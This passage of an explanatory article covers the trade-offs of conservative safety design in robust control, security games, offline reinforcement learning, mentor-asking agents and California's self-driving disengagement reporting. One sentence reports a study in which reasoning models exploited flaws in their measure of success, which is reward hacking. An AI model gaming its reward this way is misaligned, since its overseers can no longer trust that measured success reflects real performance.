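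The robust controller's overall loss of performance without model error and its advantage with the worst model error both came entirely from control effort. The design was mainly meant to keep the final position error small, but the guaranteed limits on that error hardly differed between the two controllers. They differed more when Buch and Seiler analysed motor disturbances and measurement noise separately. With motor disturbances alone, the robust controller had a gain of 0.077 without model error, compared with 0.066 for the other controller, and 0.093 with the worst model error, compared with 0.102. With measurement noise alone, the robust controller was slightly better in both cases, at 0.047 compared with 0.050 and 0.061 compared with 0.068. A single figure for the overall loss can therefore hide which parts of performance a safeguard reduces and which it protects.

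Computing the robust controller took 11.7 hours on a desktop computer, compared with 49.8 seconds for the nominal one.

The table contains only upper limits, so the real differences could be larger or smaller. Buch and Seiler also looked for the worst behaviour they could actually produce when motor disturbances affect the final position, which they measured in different units. They tried 100 random model errors and calculated the most damaging disturbance for each. The highest gain they found was 1.001 for the nominal controller, against a guaranteed limit of 1.02, and 0.903 for the robust controller, against a limit of 0.93. Each controller's true worst case lies between its two numbers, so the conservatism gap is at most about 2% for the nominal controller and 3% for the robust one. The two ranges don't overlap, so the robust controller is better in the worst case, with a gain between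 7% and 11.5% lower.

### Bracketing the true worst case

Control engineers use the same approach of bracketing the truth between two bounds for a more general question, which is how large a model error a controller can tolerate before the system becomes unstable. The *structured singular value*, written μ, is

μ = 1 / (size of the smallest model error that makes the system unstable).

If the smallest destabilizing error has size 0.5, μ is 2. "Structured" means that only errors of a specified form count. For instance, the form may specify that an error in one sensor and an error in one motor are independent.

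Suppose a signal travels back and forth between two components with unknown errors δ₁ and δ₂, and is multiplied by 4 in one direction and by 0.25 in the other. One trip around the loop, including the errors, multiplies the signal by 4 × 0.25 × δ₁ × δ₂ = δ₁δ₂. Instability requires this product to reach 1, so at least one error must have size 1 or more, and μ = 1.

A cruder analysis ignores the structure and allows any error that mixes the two components' signals. An error that leaked a quarter of one component's input into the other's output could then destabilize the system, because the factor of 4 would bring the signal back at full strength. This analysis gives 4 instead of 1 and guarantees stability only for errors below 0.25. An engineer who relied on it and needed to tolerate errors of 0.5 would reject an adequate controller.

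The standard remedy is to change the units of the signals, which can't affect whether the system is stable. In suitable units, the factors 4 and 0.25 both become 1, and the cruder analysis gives the correct answer of 1. The usual upper bound on μ comes from searching for the units that give the lowest result.

The search doesn't always reach the true value. According to *Five-Full-Block Structured Singular Values of Real Matrices Equal Their Upper Bounds* (2020), the upper bound is exact for up to three independent blocks of error, or up to five if the matrix that describes the rest of the system contains only real numbers. *Bounded Real Lemma and structured singular value versus diagonal scaling* (2014) notes that in general there is no limit to how far the upper bound can exceed μ. Computing μ is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it for every system in a time that grows only moderately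 with the system's size. *Matrix Nearness Problems Revisited* (2026) gives this as the reason research concentrates on bounds.

The lower bound comes from a search for a specific error that destabilizes the system. If the search finds one, μ is at least 1 divided by that error's size, even if a smaller destabilizing error exists. The upper bound, by contrast, gives a size below which no error can destabilize the system. The conservatism gap is at most the distance between the two bounds, and part of that distance may only reflect an incomplete search.

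*Exact Solution for the Rank-One Structured Singular Value with Repeated Complex Full-Block* (2023) gives a method for computing μ exactly for systems with a particularly simple form, so the earlier bounds could be checked against the true values. The lower bounds were within 1% of the exact values and the upper bounds within 5%. When the gap between the bounds was larger, most of it came from the upper bound being too cautious.

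Engineers can narrow the gap between the upper and lower bounds with more computation. *Parallel Branch and Bound Algorithm for Computing Maximal Structured Singular Value* (2008) describes a method that splits the problem into pieces and calculates both bounds for each. It discards every piece whose upper bound is too low to matter, given the highest lower bound found so far, and keeps splitting the others until the remaining gap is within a chosen tolerance. For difficult systems, the number of pieces can become unmanageable.

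A more accurate description of the errors can also reduce conservatism. *Structured Singular Value of a Repeated Complex Full-Block Uncertainty* (Mushtaq, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) analyses fluid between two plates, one sliding past the other, to find which wave patterns could most easily make the flow turbulent. In the model, the same unknown block appears three times. Standard software couldn't represent this repetition, so earlier researchers had treated the three copies as independent, which includes combinations of errors that can't occur. Accounting for the repetition lowered the upper bounds overall and removed a prominent peak at one wave pattern, but the calculation took about four hours instead of two minutes.

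The distance between the bounds averaged 0.46% with the wrong structure and 3.8% with the right one, so it didn't reflect this improvement. It was larger with the right structure partly because Mushtaq and colleagues let the more computationally intensive calculation stop once the bounds were within 5% of each other. The older analysis produced very tight bounds, but for a larger uncertainty set than the real one. Tight bounds are evidence of a small conservatism gap only if the uncertainty set describes the real system.

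### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Another way to reduce conservatism is to accept a small chance of failure. Renganathan (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in the Gap Metric*, developed guarantees of this kind using the *gap*, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how differently two systems relate their inputs to their outputs. A controller with a stability margin *b* is certain to stabilize every system whose gap from the model is less than *b*. If the true system's parameters are random, the gap is random too. Renganathan assumes that the parameters follow a normal distribution and shows that

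probability of stability ≥ 1 − exp(−(*b* − *g*)² / (2σ²*L*²)),

where *g* is the average gap and must be less than *b*, σ is the spread of the parameters, and *L* is a limit on how fast the gap changes with them.

The designer can choose an acceptable probability of failure and calculate how far *b* must exceed *g*. Lowering that probability from 5% to 0.1% increases the required margin by about half. Since *b* can't exceed 1, the formula can't guarantee stability with certainty for any controller. A designer who accepts 5% can use the smaller margin to improve performance.

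Renganathan tested the formula on a simple system with two random parameters. The controller's margin was 0.7071 and the average gap was 0.3032, so the formula guaranteed stability with a probability of at least 55.6%. In 10,000 simulated systems, the gap stayed below the margin 97.8% of the time. Even this understates the controller's reliability, because a system with a larger gap may still be stable. The exact condition for stability is easy to derive in this example, and it holds with a probability of about 99.98%. A guarantee that allows some risk can therefore still be very conservative. The formula is conservative here because it covers any system within a given gap, although only two parameters vary, and because it uses a general limit on how fast the gap can change. In a second experiment, Renganathan's upper bound on an average gain was 4.86, compared with a simulated value of 0.56.

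The main objection to probabilistic guarantees is that the cases they leave out may be the ones that matter most. A 0.1% chance of failure is much worse if the failure is a crash than if it is a slow response, but the formula counts both the same. In a system like Renganathan's, the rarest parameter values are also those that make it diverge fastest. *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* replies that worst-case guarantees leave cases out too. It proves that, for a broad class of simple feedback systems, every controller that is safe throughout a bounded set of conditions becomes unstable somewhere outside it.

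That reply is sound, but it doesn't make small probabilities easier to estimate. In Renganathan's first example, the chance of instability is about 1 in 5,000 if each parameter has the assumed spread of 0.25, but about 1 in 26 if the spread is really 0.5. Simulations that used the wrong spread would not reveal the error, however many were run.

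## Defending against the wrong worst case

A safeguard can reduce performance and still protect nothing if its designer prepared for the wrong threat. In the opening table, the owner of design C lost 80 units under conditions nobody had listed. Such losses are a particular concern in computer security, because the threat comes from another person and the defender has to guess how much that person knows.

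### Assuming an all-knowing attacker

Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, studied what happens when that guess is too high. They model an attack as a *stochastic Bayesian game*. The game is stochastic because the players' moves change the network's state partly at random, and Bayesian because the players must act on beliefs about things they can't see.

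The network is a set of connected computers, each with a certain probability that a basic attack on it succeeds. The attacker wants to spread ransomware, which locks computers until the owner pays. In each step, it can attack a neighbouring computer with either a basic attack, which may fail, or one that uses more resources but always succeeds. It can also move, wait, or trigger the ransomware and end the game. At the same time, the defender can scan for compromised computers, make computers harder to attack, restore them to a clean state, or wait.

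The attacker knows which computers it controls, while the defender mostly relies on alerts, some of which are false. Suppose an attacker's activity triggers an alert with probability *p*, and harmless activity does so with probability *q*. The chance of an alert is then *p* + *q* − *pq* with an attacker present and *q* without one. For *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.1, that is 37% compared with 10%. As alerts accumulate, the defender becomes more confident that an attacker is present, and it acts once its confidence passes a threshold. If the attacker knows *p*, *q* and the threshold, it can trigger the ransomware just before another move would risk crossing the threshold; otherwise it has to guess when to do so.

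Galinkin and colleagues trained defenders by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The "optimistic" defender trained against an attacker that saw only the computers it controlled and their neighbours, and not how vulnerable they were. The "pessimistic" defender trained against an attacker that saw everything the defender saw. Each pair played 3,000 games on randomly generated networks of 50 computers, with the attacker learning as well as the defender. The attacker won by controlling more than 80% of the network, and the defender won by removing the attacker or preventing this until the game ended. Each defender then played 500 test games against each kind of attacker, and against a scripted attacker that neither defender had trained against.

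The optimistic defender earned a higher average reward across the tests, although both did well against the scripted attacker. The pessimistic defender did especially badly against the attacker that knew little. It restored a computer, the move to which the simulation assigns the highest cost, in 42% of its turns, compared with 33% for the optimistic defender. Its average cost per turn was about 8.5% higher. Galinkin and colleagues do not convert the difference in reward into a percentage, and the rewards have no natural unit, so the experiment shows that the pessimistic defender did worse but does not give a size for the loss that applies elsewhere.

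Part of the loss probably comes from the training rather than the assumption about the attacker. In the pessimistic setting, the attacker quickly learned to win, and the defender learned to keep its losses small and stopped exploring ways to win. Training for up to 10,000 games made the defender's results worse. A different learning method might have found a better defence against the same attacker.

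The all-knowing attacker also doesn't seem to have been this defender's worst case, since the attacker that knew little did better against it. An attacker can always ignore extra information, so an all-knowing attacker that played perfectly would have done at least as well as the one that knew little. The pessimistic defender had prepared for one particular well-informed opponent rather than the strongest possible one.

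The simulation leaves out much that would matter on a real network. Each computer is either compromised or not, false alerts are equally common on all of them, and there is a single attacker with a single aim. Every game includes an attacker, so the results don't show how much harm the defender's overreactions would do on a network that nobody is attacking. Real attackers are people, and they can't practise for thousands of games against the defence they intend to break. The simulation can't show how much they typically know, which is an empirical question.

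### Chance and an adversary

Defenders still need to plan for more than the average case. In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested controllers for simulated robots while an attacker falsified the robots' sensor readings within a fixed limit. One controller for a four-legged robot earned a reward of 5,359 without interference and 5,366 with random errors. When an attacker optimized the errors within the same limit, the reward fell to 220. Testing this controller only with random errors would have missed the vulnerability.

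How often a weakness appears in ordinary use is a poor predictor of how often an opponent will exploit it, because opponents search for weaknesses, as people who probe AI filters do. In the opening table, the unprotected design A had the highest expected payoff only because extreme conditions were rare, but an opponent who can cause those conditions can make them common.

An example from learning theory shows why averages fail here. Suppose a program has to learn a cut-off between 0 and 1. It guesses whether each number in a series lies above or below the cut-off, and learns the answer after each guess. If the numbers are random, the range in which the cut-off could still lie keeps shrinking, so fewer and fewer numbers fall inside it. An opponent who chooses the numbers can place every one inside that range, so the program can go on making mistakes indefinitely. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024),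 in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, cite cut-offs as a simple class of rules with this problem. They also note that learning becomes possible if the opponent can choose only a sufficiently spread-out distribution from which the numbers are drawn.

Worst-case planning is easiest to justify when an opponent can see the defence, search it freely for weaknesses and act precisely. Many opponents can't do all of this. Liu and colleagues point out that someone who wants to falsify a robot's sensor readings may first have to get past well-protected sensors, and that even researchers find it hard to compute the most damaging attack.

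### Keeping several defences

A defender who doesn't know how strong the opponent is can prepare several defences and learn which one to use. Liu and colleagues trained five *policies*, or rules for choosing actions, for each robot, adding each new one because it did better than the existing ones against some attacker. At the start of each run, the robot picks one of the five at random, with a higher probability for policies that earned more reward in earlier runs. The method divides each reward by the probability of picking that policy, so that rarely used policies get a fair comparison.

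The table compares this adaptive method with WocaR-PPO, its most robust rival in most tests, which trains a single fixed policy for the worst case. Each cell gives WocaR-PPO's average reward, then the adaptive method's.

| Robot | No attack | Random errors | Strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 / 3,652 | 3,633 / 3,653 | 2,579 / 2,896 |
| Walker | 4,156 / 6,319 | 4,244 / 6,309 | 2,722 / 5,803 |
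| Half-cheetah | 6,032 / 7,095 | 5,969 / 6,297 | 4,269 / 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 / 5,769 | 5,558 / 5,630 | 3,164 / 4,312 |

The adaptive method did better in every cell, by 0.6% to 113%. Liu and colleagues also tested two attacks of intermediate strength. Across all the tests, their method beat every fixed policy in 19 of 20 comparisons, although some differences were small relative to the variation between runs. It also earned more on average when the attacker kept switching between the strongest attack and no attack. Training took about twice as long. These comparisons are all between protected controllers, so they don't show how much performance is lost relative to an unprotected one.

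The method needs time to find the best of its policies. Liu and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much less reward it earns, on average, than that policy would have earned. With five policies and 800 runs, this limit is about 20% of the highest possible reward. In their experiments, the robots found the best policy within 800 runs. Hundreds of runs are acceptable if a bad run only means that a simulated robot falls over, but a company can't suffer hundreds of ransomware attacks to find out which defence works. Five policies may also be too few. Liu and colleagues construct a problem with *H* steps in which any set of fewer than 2^*H* policies does substantially worse than the best possible policy against some attacker.

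### Pessimism about missing data

Designers also use pessimism when there is no opponent. In *offline reinforcement learning*, a program learns from a fixed set of records, such as a hospital's past treatments, and can't try anything new to check its estimates. An action that appears only a few times in the records may look best by luck, and a program that picks the action with the highest average result is especially likely to choose one like this.

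Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, correct for this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty:

pessimistic value = estimated reward now + estimated value of what follows − penalty.

The penalty must, with high probability, be at least as large as the error in the estimate. Programs that can experiment often add a bonus for uncertain actions instead, because trying them produces useful data, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

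When there is only one decision to make, the formula can take a simpler form, which Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) analyse in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*:

score = average reward in the data − β/√*n*,

where *n* is the number of times the action appears and β sets the degree of pessimism.

Suppose a hospital's records cover two treatments. The standard one worked for 60 of 100 patients, and a newer one for 3 of 4. With β = 1, the standard treatment scores 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 and the newer one scores 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25, so the program chooses the standard treatment.

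- If the true success rates are 60% for the standard treatment and 40% for the newer one, pessimism has prevented a mistake. The newer treatment's good record was luck, and not very unusual luck. A treatment that works 40% of the time will help at least three of four patients about 18% of the time.
- If the newer treatment really works 80% of the time, the same rule applied to the same data lowers the success rate by 20 percentage points. Because the program never uses the newer treatment, it never finds out.

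Suppose each action's true success rate lies within β/√*n* of its recorded average, where *n* is the number of records for that action. The pessimistic choice then falls short of the best one by at most 2β/√*n*, using the best action's *n*. In the example, the shortfall is at most 0.2 if the standard treatment is best. If the newer one is best, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. Pessimism therefore protects well when the records contain many examples of good decisions.

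Xiao and colleagues prove that pessimistic, neutral and optimistic scoring have nearly the same worst-case regret, and that no method is close to the best in every situation. In their simulations with two actions, pessimism and optimism each did best in half of the cases. Pessimism has the advantage when there are many actions, because optimism does better only if the data cover the bad actions well and neglect all the good ones. If there are ten actions and a random five have plenty of data, pessimism has the better guarantee with at least 99.6% probability. Real records are not random in this way, because experienced doctors mostly choose treatments that work. Such records favour pessimism, while records of poor decisions favour trying something else.

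Experiments show a similar pattern. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025) varied the penalty on 12 datasets from simulated robots. The average score was 80.1 without a penalty, 80.4 with a weight of 0.2, 73.1 with a weight of 1 and 57.4 with a weight of 5. Heavy penalties significantly reduced performance on six of eight low-quality datasets across their benchmarks. On one medium-quality dataset, however, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. Ni and colleagues had tuned the other settings for the version without a penalty, which probably made penalties look somewhat worse than they are.

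The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. *Generalization in offline RL* (2026) proves that, in problems with certain symmetries, even an arbitrarily large penalty that respects those symmetries need not harm performance in new situations.

A penalty can also become the wrong protection when a model resumes learning. In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models on fixed data with different degrees of conservatism, then let them learn from new feedback. The more conservative the initial training, the more damage the models later did by exploiting flaws in the measure of success.

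### Asking a mentor

Without a penalty, Ni and colleagues' program can try unfamiliar actions while in use and keep those that work. This is unsuitable if a single bad action could do lasting harm. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a theoretical agent that can instead hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human expert.

The agent considers many models of how the world works and assigns each a probability. It takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a chosen level, then picks the policy whose worst result across those models is best. Suppose three models have probabilities of 85%, 12% and 3%. A familiar action gives a reward of 0.5 under all of them, while a new action gives 0.9 under the first model and 0 under the other two. With the level at 80%, the agent considers only the first model and takes the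 new action. With the level at 95%, it also considers the second model and takes the familiar action. Cohen and Hutter remark that the agent appears to believe there is an adversary in its environment, even though the environment may be indifferent to the agent.

To decide whether to ask the mentor, the agent draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs. It calculates what the mentor would earn under those models, and asks the mentor when this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random amount. For example, if the mentor would earn 0.8, the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, and the random amount is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent asks with 15% probability. When its worst-case value is zero, the agent always asks.

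Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability of asking the mentor approaches zero over time and that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that the true world and the mentor's true policy are among the models the agent considers, and it doesn't establish how quickly the probability falls. Over a million steps, the agent would ask roughly 14 times if the probability of asking at step *t* were 1/*t*, and roughly 2,000 times if it were 1/√*t*. Both rates are consistent with the theorem, so no one can use it to work out how much of the mentor's time to budget for.

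The main safety result concerns events that have never happened before. The probability that the agent causes such an event without the mentor is at most (1 − level)/(*cw*), where *w* is the probability the agent initially gave to the true model and *c* depends on the event. If *cw* is 0.001, keeping this limit at 1% requires a level of 99.999%. The designers don't need to describe the event, which is a major advantage when they can't list every possible disaster. But the theorem doesn't distinguish disasters from unprecedented benefits, so the agent would tend to avoid both. The agent is also impractical to compute unless the set of models is very simple.

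Plaut and colleagues do give rates, but for a different agent. They assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. Even then, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help in a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. Their algorithm avoids this if the mentor's behaviour comes from a class of rules that is simple enough to learn. The number of questions in *T* steps then grows no faster than roughly *T* to the power (4*d* + 1)/(4*d* + 2), where *d* is the number of quantities that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper limit for a million steps is 100,000 questions if *d* is 1 and about 720,000 if *d* is 10. The actual numbers could be much lower, but an agent that is guaranteed to stop needing help eventually could still ask for it in most of its first million steps.

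## What self-driving disengagement data show

Cohen and Hutter's agent, which hands difficult decisions to a mentor, exists only in theory, but self-driving cars have been handing control to people on California's roads since 2014. During testing, a driver sits at the wheel as a safeguard and intervenes by taking over when something seems wrong. California required companies to report these takeovers every year, which produced a public record covering more than a decade. The state dropped the requirement in April 2026 because the counts were a poor measure of safety. They are an even poorer measure of what is lost by being cautious.

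### What companies had to count

California's rules defined a *disengagement* as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take "immediate manual control of the vehicle". For driverless cars, the term covered switching off the technology to protect the vehicle, its occupants or the public, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). *Mutual Benefit* (2024) points out that the rules did not clearly define "immediate" or "safe operation", so companies had some freedom to decide which takeovers counted.

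Every company with a testing permit had to report to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the reports left out simulations, testing on private roads or in other states, and driver-assistance systems, which handle only part of the driving. They also left out all driving under a deployment permit, which companies need for commercial service.

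The last reports covered more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, of which 4.192 million were driverless. By comparison, the California State Assembly puts the total for Waymo, a robotaxi company with a deployment permit, at 61.5 million miles from 2023 to September 2025. As commercial services grew, the reports covered a shrinking share of the driving.

People used disengagements to measure safety partly because they are more common than serious crashes, which are so rare that demonstrating a difference in safety takes hundreds of millions of miles (Lin, Guo and colleagues, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, 2026). *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) puts the rate for Waymo and Cruise at around 100 disengagements per million miles between December 2017 and November 2019. The lowest rate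 for any company in 2019 was 76 per million miles, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021). The California DMV warned that it had not designed the disengagement reports for comparing companies, although such figures make it easy to rank them.

### Needed and needless takeovers

Whether a takeover was useful depends on what would have happened without it. That gives four possibilities:

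| | Harm without a takeover | No harm without a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Driver took over | Needed takeover | Needless takeover |
| Driver did not take over | Missed danger | Uneventful driving |

A needless takeover is a false positive, as when an AI filter blocks a harmless request. The disengagement count adds needed and needless takeovers together and ignores missed dangers. Suppose two fleets each drive a million miles and report 100 disengagements:

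| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed takeovers | 90 | 10 |
| Needless takeovers | 10 | 90 |
| Missed dangers | 5 | 1 |
| Disengagements per million miles | 100 | 100 |
| Harmful events if nobody had taken over | 95 | 11 |
| Share of takeovers that were needless | 10% | 90% |
| Share of dangers that drivers caught | 95% | 91% |

Fleet B's software is far safer, but its drivers interrupt it needlessly nine times as often, so someone who sees only the disengagement rate can't tell the fleets apart.

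The disengagement rate can also fall while the roads become more dangerous. Suppose fleet B's drivers start waiting longer before they take over. They avoid half of their needless takeovers but also miss two needed ones. The rate drops from 100 to 53, which looks like progress, but harmful events rise from one to three.

Drivers have to decide whether to take over before they know how a situation will end, so even a 90% share of needless takeovers doesn't prove that they are too cautious. If a needless takeover costs $5 in lost testing time and a collision costs $50,000, taking over makes sense whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 10,000. Even if a driver judged every risk perfectly and followed this rule, most of the takeovers could still be needless.

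The software, like the driver, can be too cautious, and a takeover may correct this. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that slows for a pedestrian on the sidewalk near a crosswalk. The driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and returns to the original speed. This takeover probably wouldn't count as a disengagement under California's definition, because safety didn't require it. A car that hesitated at every junction could therefore have a very low disengagement rate while delaying its passengers and everyone behind it.

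### Roads, company policies and incentives

Companies test on different roads, which can affect the disengagement rate more than the quality of their software does. Suppose a company's software has 20 disengagements per million miles in the suburbs and 200 downtown. Its overall rate is 38 if 90% of its miles are in the suburbs, but 182 if 90% are downtown. A competitor with half as many disengagements per mile on both kinds of road, but 90% of its miles downtown, has a rate of 91. It looks more than twice as bad as the first company would if that company drove 90% of its miles in the suburbs.

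Outsiders couldn't correct for this because, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* notes, the data did not record the types of road the cars drove on. The software also changed from year to year and sometimes within a year, and the threshold at which it handed control back to the driver could change too. A company that raised this threshold would report fewer disengagements even if its cars drove no better.

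Company policy also affects how often drivers choose to take over. One company may tell its drivers to take over at the first doubt, while another may tell them to wait so that engineers can see what the software does. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an analysis in which disengagements by the software became less common while the rate of manual takeovers stayed high, and interprets this as a continuing lack of trust in the technology. Lack of trust could explain the pattern, but so could harder test routes or an unchanged instruction to be careful. Showing that the drivers trusted the software too little would require data on how many of their takeovers were unnecessary.

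Publishing the counts also gave companies a reason to keep them low. A company could lower its count by building better cars, but also by testing on easy roads, moving difficult tests to another state, deciding that borderline takeovers had not been necessary for safety, or asking drivers to wait longer before taking over. Most of these methods don't require a false report. The incentive doesn't prove that any company acted on it. Lin and colleagues point out more generally that the company usually holds the most complete data and also has an interest in the conclusion. They want companies to disclose their definitions and assumptions so that others can interpret the results, but they don't reject company data because of this interest.

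### Replaying a takeover in simulation

A company can estimate which takeovers were needed by simulating what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened. This is a *counterfactual* simulation, meaning one of events that did not happen. Schwall and colleagues, who worked at Waymo, describe the procedure:

1. Start the simulation with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, and feed the recorded sensor data to the software version that the car was running.
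2. Check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user. If it doesn't, count no contact.
3. If they overlap, replace the other road user's recorded movement with the output of a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision.
4. If they still touch, estimate the severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The third step is needed because the other person's recorded behaviour was partly a response to the takeover. In the pedestrian example, the driver behind had no reason to brake because the test driver had returned to the original speed. A simulation that replayed the recorded movement of the driver behind could show a collision with the slowing car, even though any attentive driver would have avoided it.

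Schwall and colleagues studied 6.1 million miles driven with test drivers around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 driverless miles driven between January 2019 and September 2020. The cars used roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph and did not run driverless in heavy rain or dust storms. They made contact with another road user 20 times. Simulations of what would have happened if the test driver had not taken over produced another 27 contacts, for a total of 47. In two of the real contacts, the driver had already taken over, and the simulation predicted a moderately worse outcome without the takeover. Schwall and colleagues scored these two by their simulated outcomes, so they report 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

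Schwall and colleagues expected none of the 47 contacts to cause severe or life-threatening injuries. Eight were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle, and five of those eight occurred in simulation. If the simulations are right, the test drivers prevented more than half of all contacts. The paper cautions against expecting the same from ordinary drivers, because Waymo selects and trains its test drivers, who can give their full attention to watching for hazards.

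The study counts every switch out of autonomous mode as a disengagement, including routine ones. More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact, but this does not show that 99.9% of safety interventions were needless. The 27 simulated contacts amounted to less than 0.1% of disengagements, so there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles. Waymo's reported rate in California was about one every 10,000 miles. The roads were different, but the difference in definitions probably explains most of this gap. If California's definition and rate had applied in Phoenix, there would have been about 610 disengagements, and the 27 that prevented a contact would make up about 4% of them.

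The results also depend on how well the simulation predicts human behaviour. Waymo's model gives each road user a single response, although real people differ in how quickly they react. Suppose the other driver has an 80% chance of avoiding a collision in each of ten replays. A model that always predicts the most likely response counts no collisions, while the expected number is two. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated contacts might not have happened, and that some takeovers they classified as harmless might have prevented a contact. They suggest improving the method by assigning probabilities to the possible outcomes.

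Some individual results depend on an assumption about how one person would have behaved. In one replay, the Waymo car met a vehicle driving the wrong way at night and stopped completely, and the other vehicle hit it at 29 mph. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to react. If that driver would have swerved, the takeover was unnecessary.

The replays cover only a few seconds and don't model collisions after the first. Schwall and colleagues argue that this matters little, because in 99% of comparable police-reported collisions between vehicles, and 95% of fatal ones, no later impact was worse than the first. More seriously, outsiders can't rerun the simulations with other assumptions, because the model of human behaviour is proprietary. The sample is also too small to estimate how often severe crashes happen.

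Replaying takeovers is clearly better than counting them, because it separates needed from needless ones. But it doesn't measure how much is lost in each needless takeover, or how often the software itself is too careful. The study contains signs that careful driving can cause trouble. In 15 of the 16 rear-end collisions, real and simulated, another vehicle ran into the Waymo car. In all three contacts with pedestrians or cyclists, the car had stopped and the other person bumped into it. Schwall and colleagues concede that the car may have stopped in a way the person didn't expect.

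### What replaced disengagement reports

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says that companies had criticized disengagement reports because many takeovers are routine or discretionary, and that the department agreed. It also describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation of the autonomous mode, including precautionary ones. The old definition was narrower, so the department did not describe the scope of its own requirement consistently.

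The new measures differ in whether they capture danger, excessive caution or some of both:

| Measure | Permits covered | Danger | Excessive caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| System failures | Testing and deployment | Yes, though many failures would harm nobody | No |
| Immobilized vehicles | Driverless testing and deployment | Sometimes, as when a car blocks an ambulance | Often |
| Hard braking | Testing only | Yes, if the car had to brake | Yes, if it didn't |
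| Collisions | Testing and deployment | Yes | Only indirectly |
| Miles travelled | Testing and deployment | Needed to calculate rates | Needed to calculate rates |

A test driver's takeover now counts only if it responds to a *system failure*, a malfunction that prevents the car from driving reliably. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt* requires companies to report every such failure, "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict what would have happened. This stops a company from using its own simulator to remove embarrassing events from the record, but as a result the reports don't separate failures that would have caused harm from those that wouldn't. Companies still have to judge whether a malfunction occurred, which is unclear when the software works as designed but makes a poor decision. The public can no longer count precautionary takeovers, because they don't appear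 in the data.

*Hard braking* has the most precise definition of the measures. A company must report an event if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared, about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second, or about 7 mph. The rule applies only on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. The California DMV set the threshold to exclude harmless manoeuvres that could mislead the public about safety.

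A self-driving car should brake hard for a child who runs into the road, but braking equally hard for a shadow is a mistake that may cause a crash. According to the California State Assembly, 58% of the self-driving car crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. In 2023 the federal road safety agency investigated Cruise over inappropriate hard braking, and it closed the case in 2024 after a software recall.

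The reports can help separate justified hard braking from needless hard braking. They must give the type of object that triggered the braking, with "no recognized object" as one option, as well as its distance and how fast the car was approaching it. If the object's speed stays the same, the braking needed to avoid it is the square of the closing speed divided by twice the distance. With an object 10 metres away and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, that is 5 metres per second squared, so hard braking was justified. At 50 metres and 5 metres per second, it is only 0.25, so a car that braked hard probably overreacted. This calculation could identify many needless interventions without a company's proprietary simulator. However, companies don't have to report hard braking by cars in commercial service, which probably account for most of the driving.

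*Immobilization* comes closest to measuring excessive caution. It occurs when a driverless car stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, in person or remotely. A report of an immobilization must state how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked emergency services or stopped on rail tracks. Some immobilizations don't result from poor software decisions. In 2023, for example, activists deliberately immobilized cars by placing traffic cones on their hoods.

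The definition may also exclude important cases. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic signals went dark and Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. The California State Assembly cites this as an example of immobilization, but adds that the cars completed their trips and returned to their depot. If a car drove off by itself after several minutes, its stop would not meet the definition, no matter how much traffic it had held up.

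None of these reports records milder caution. A car can take a long detour to avoid a difficult junction, or wait for a gap in traffic three times as large as it needs, without braking hard or getting stuck. The reports also leave out any lives lost because safer cars came into use later than they could have.

California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that some provisions applied immediately and others would follow in stages. For test vehicles, the duty to report system failures, immobilizations, hard braking and miles travelled begins 120 days after the rules take effect. If they took effect on the day they were adopted, reporting began on 26 August 2026, and there will be only about four months of data by the end of the year. The last disengagement reports ended in November 2025, so neither set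 of reports appears to cover the almost nine months of testing in between.

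## The cost of waiting for a safer system

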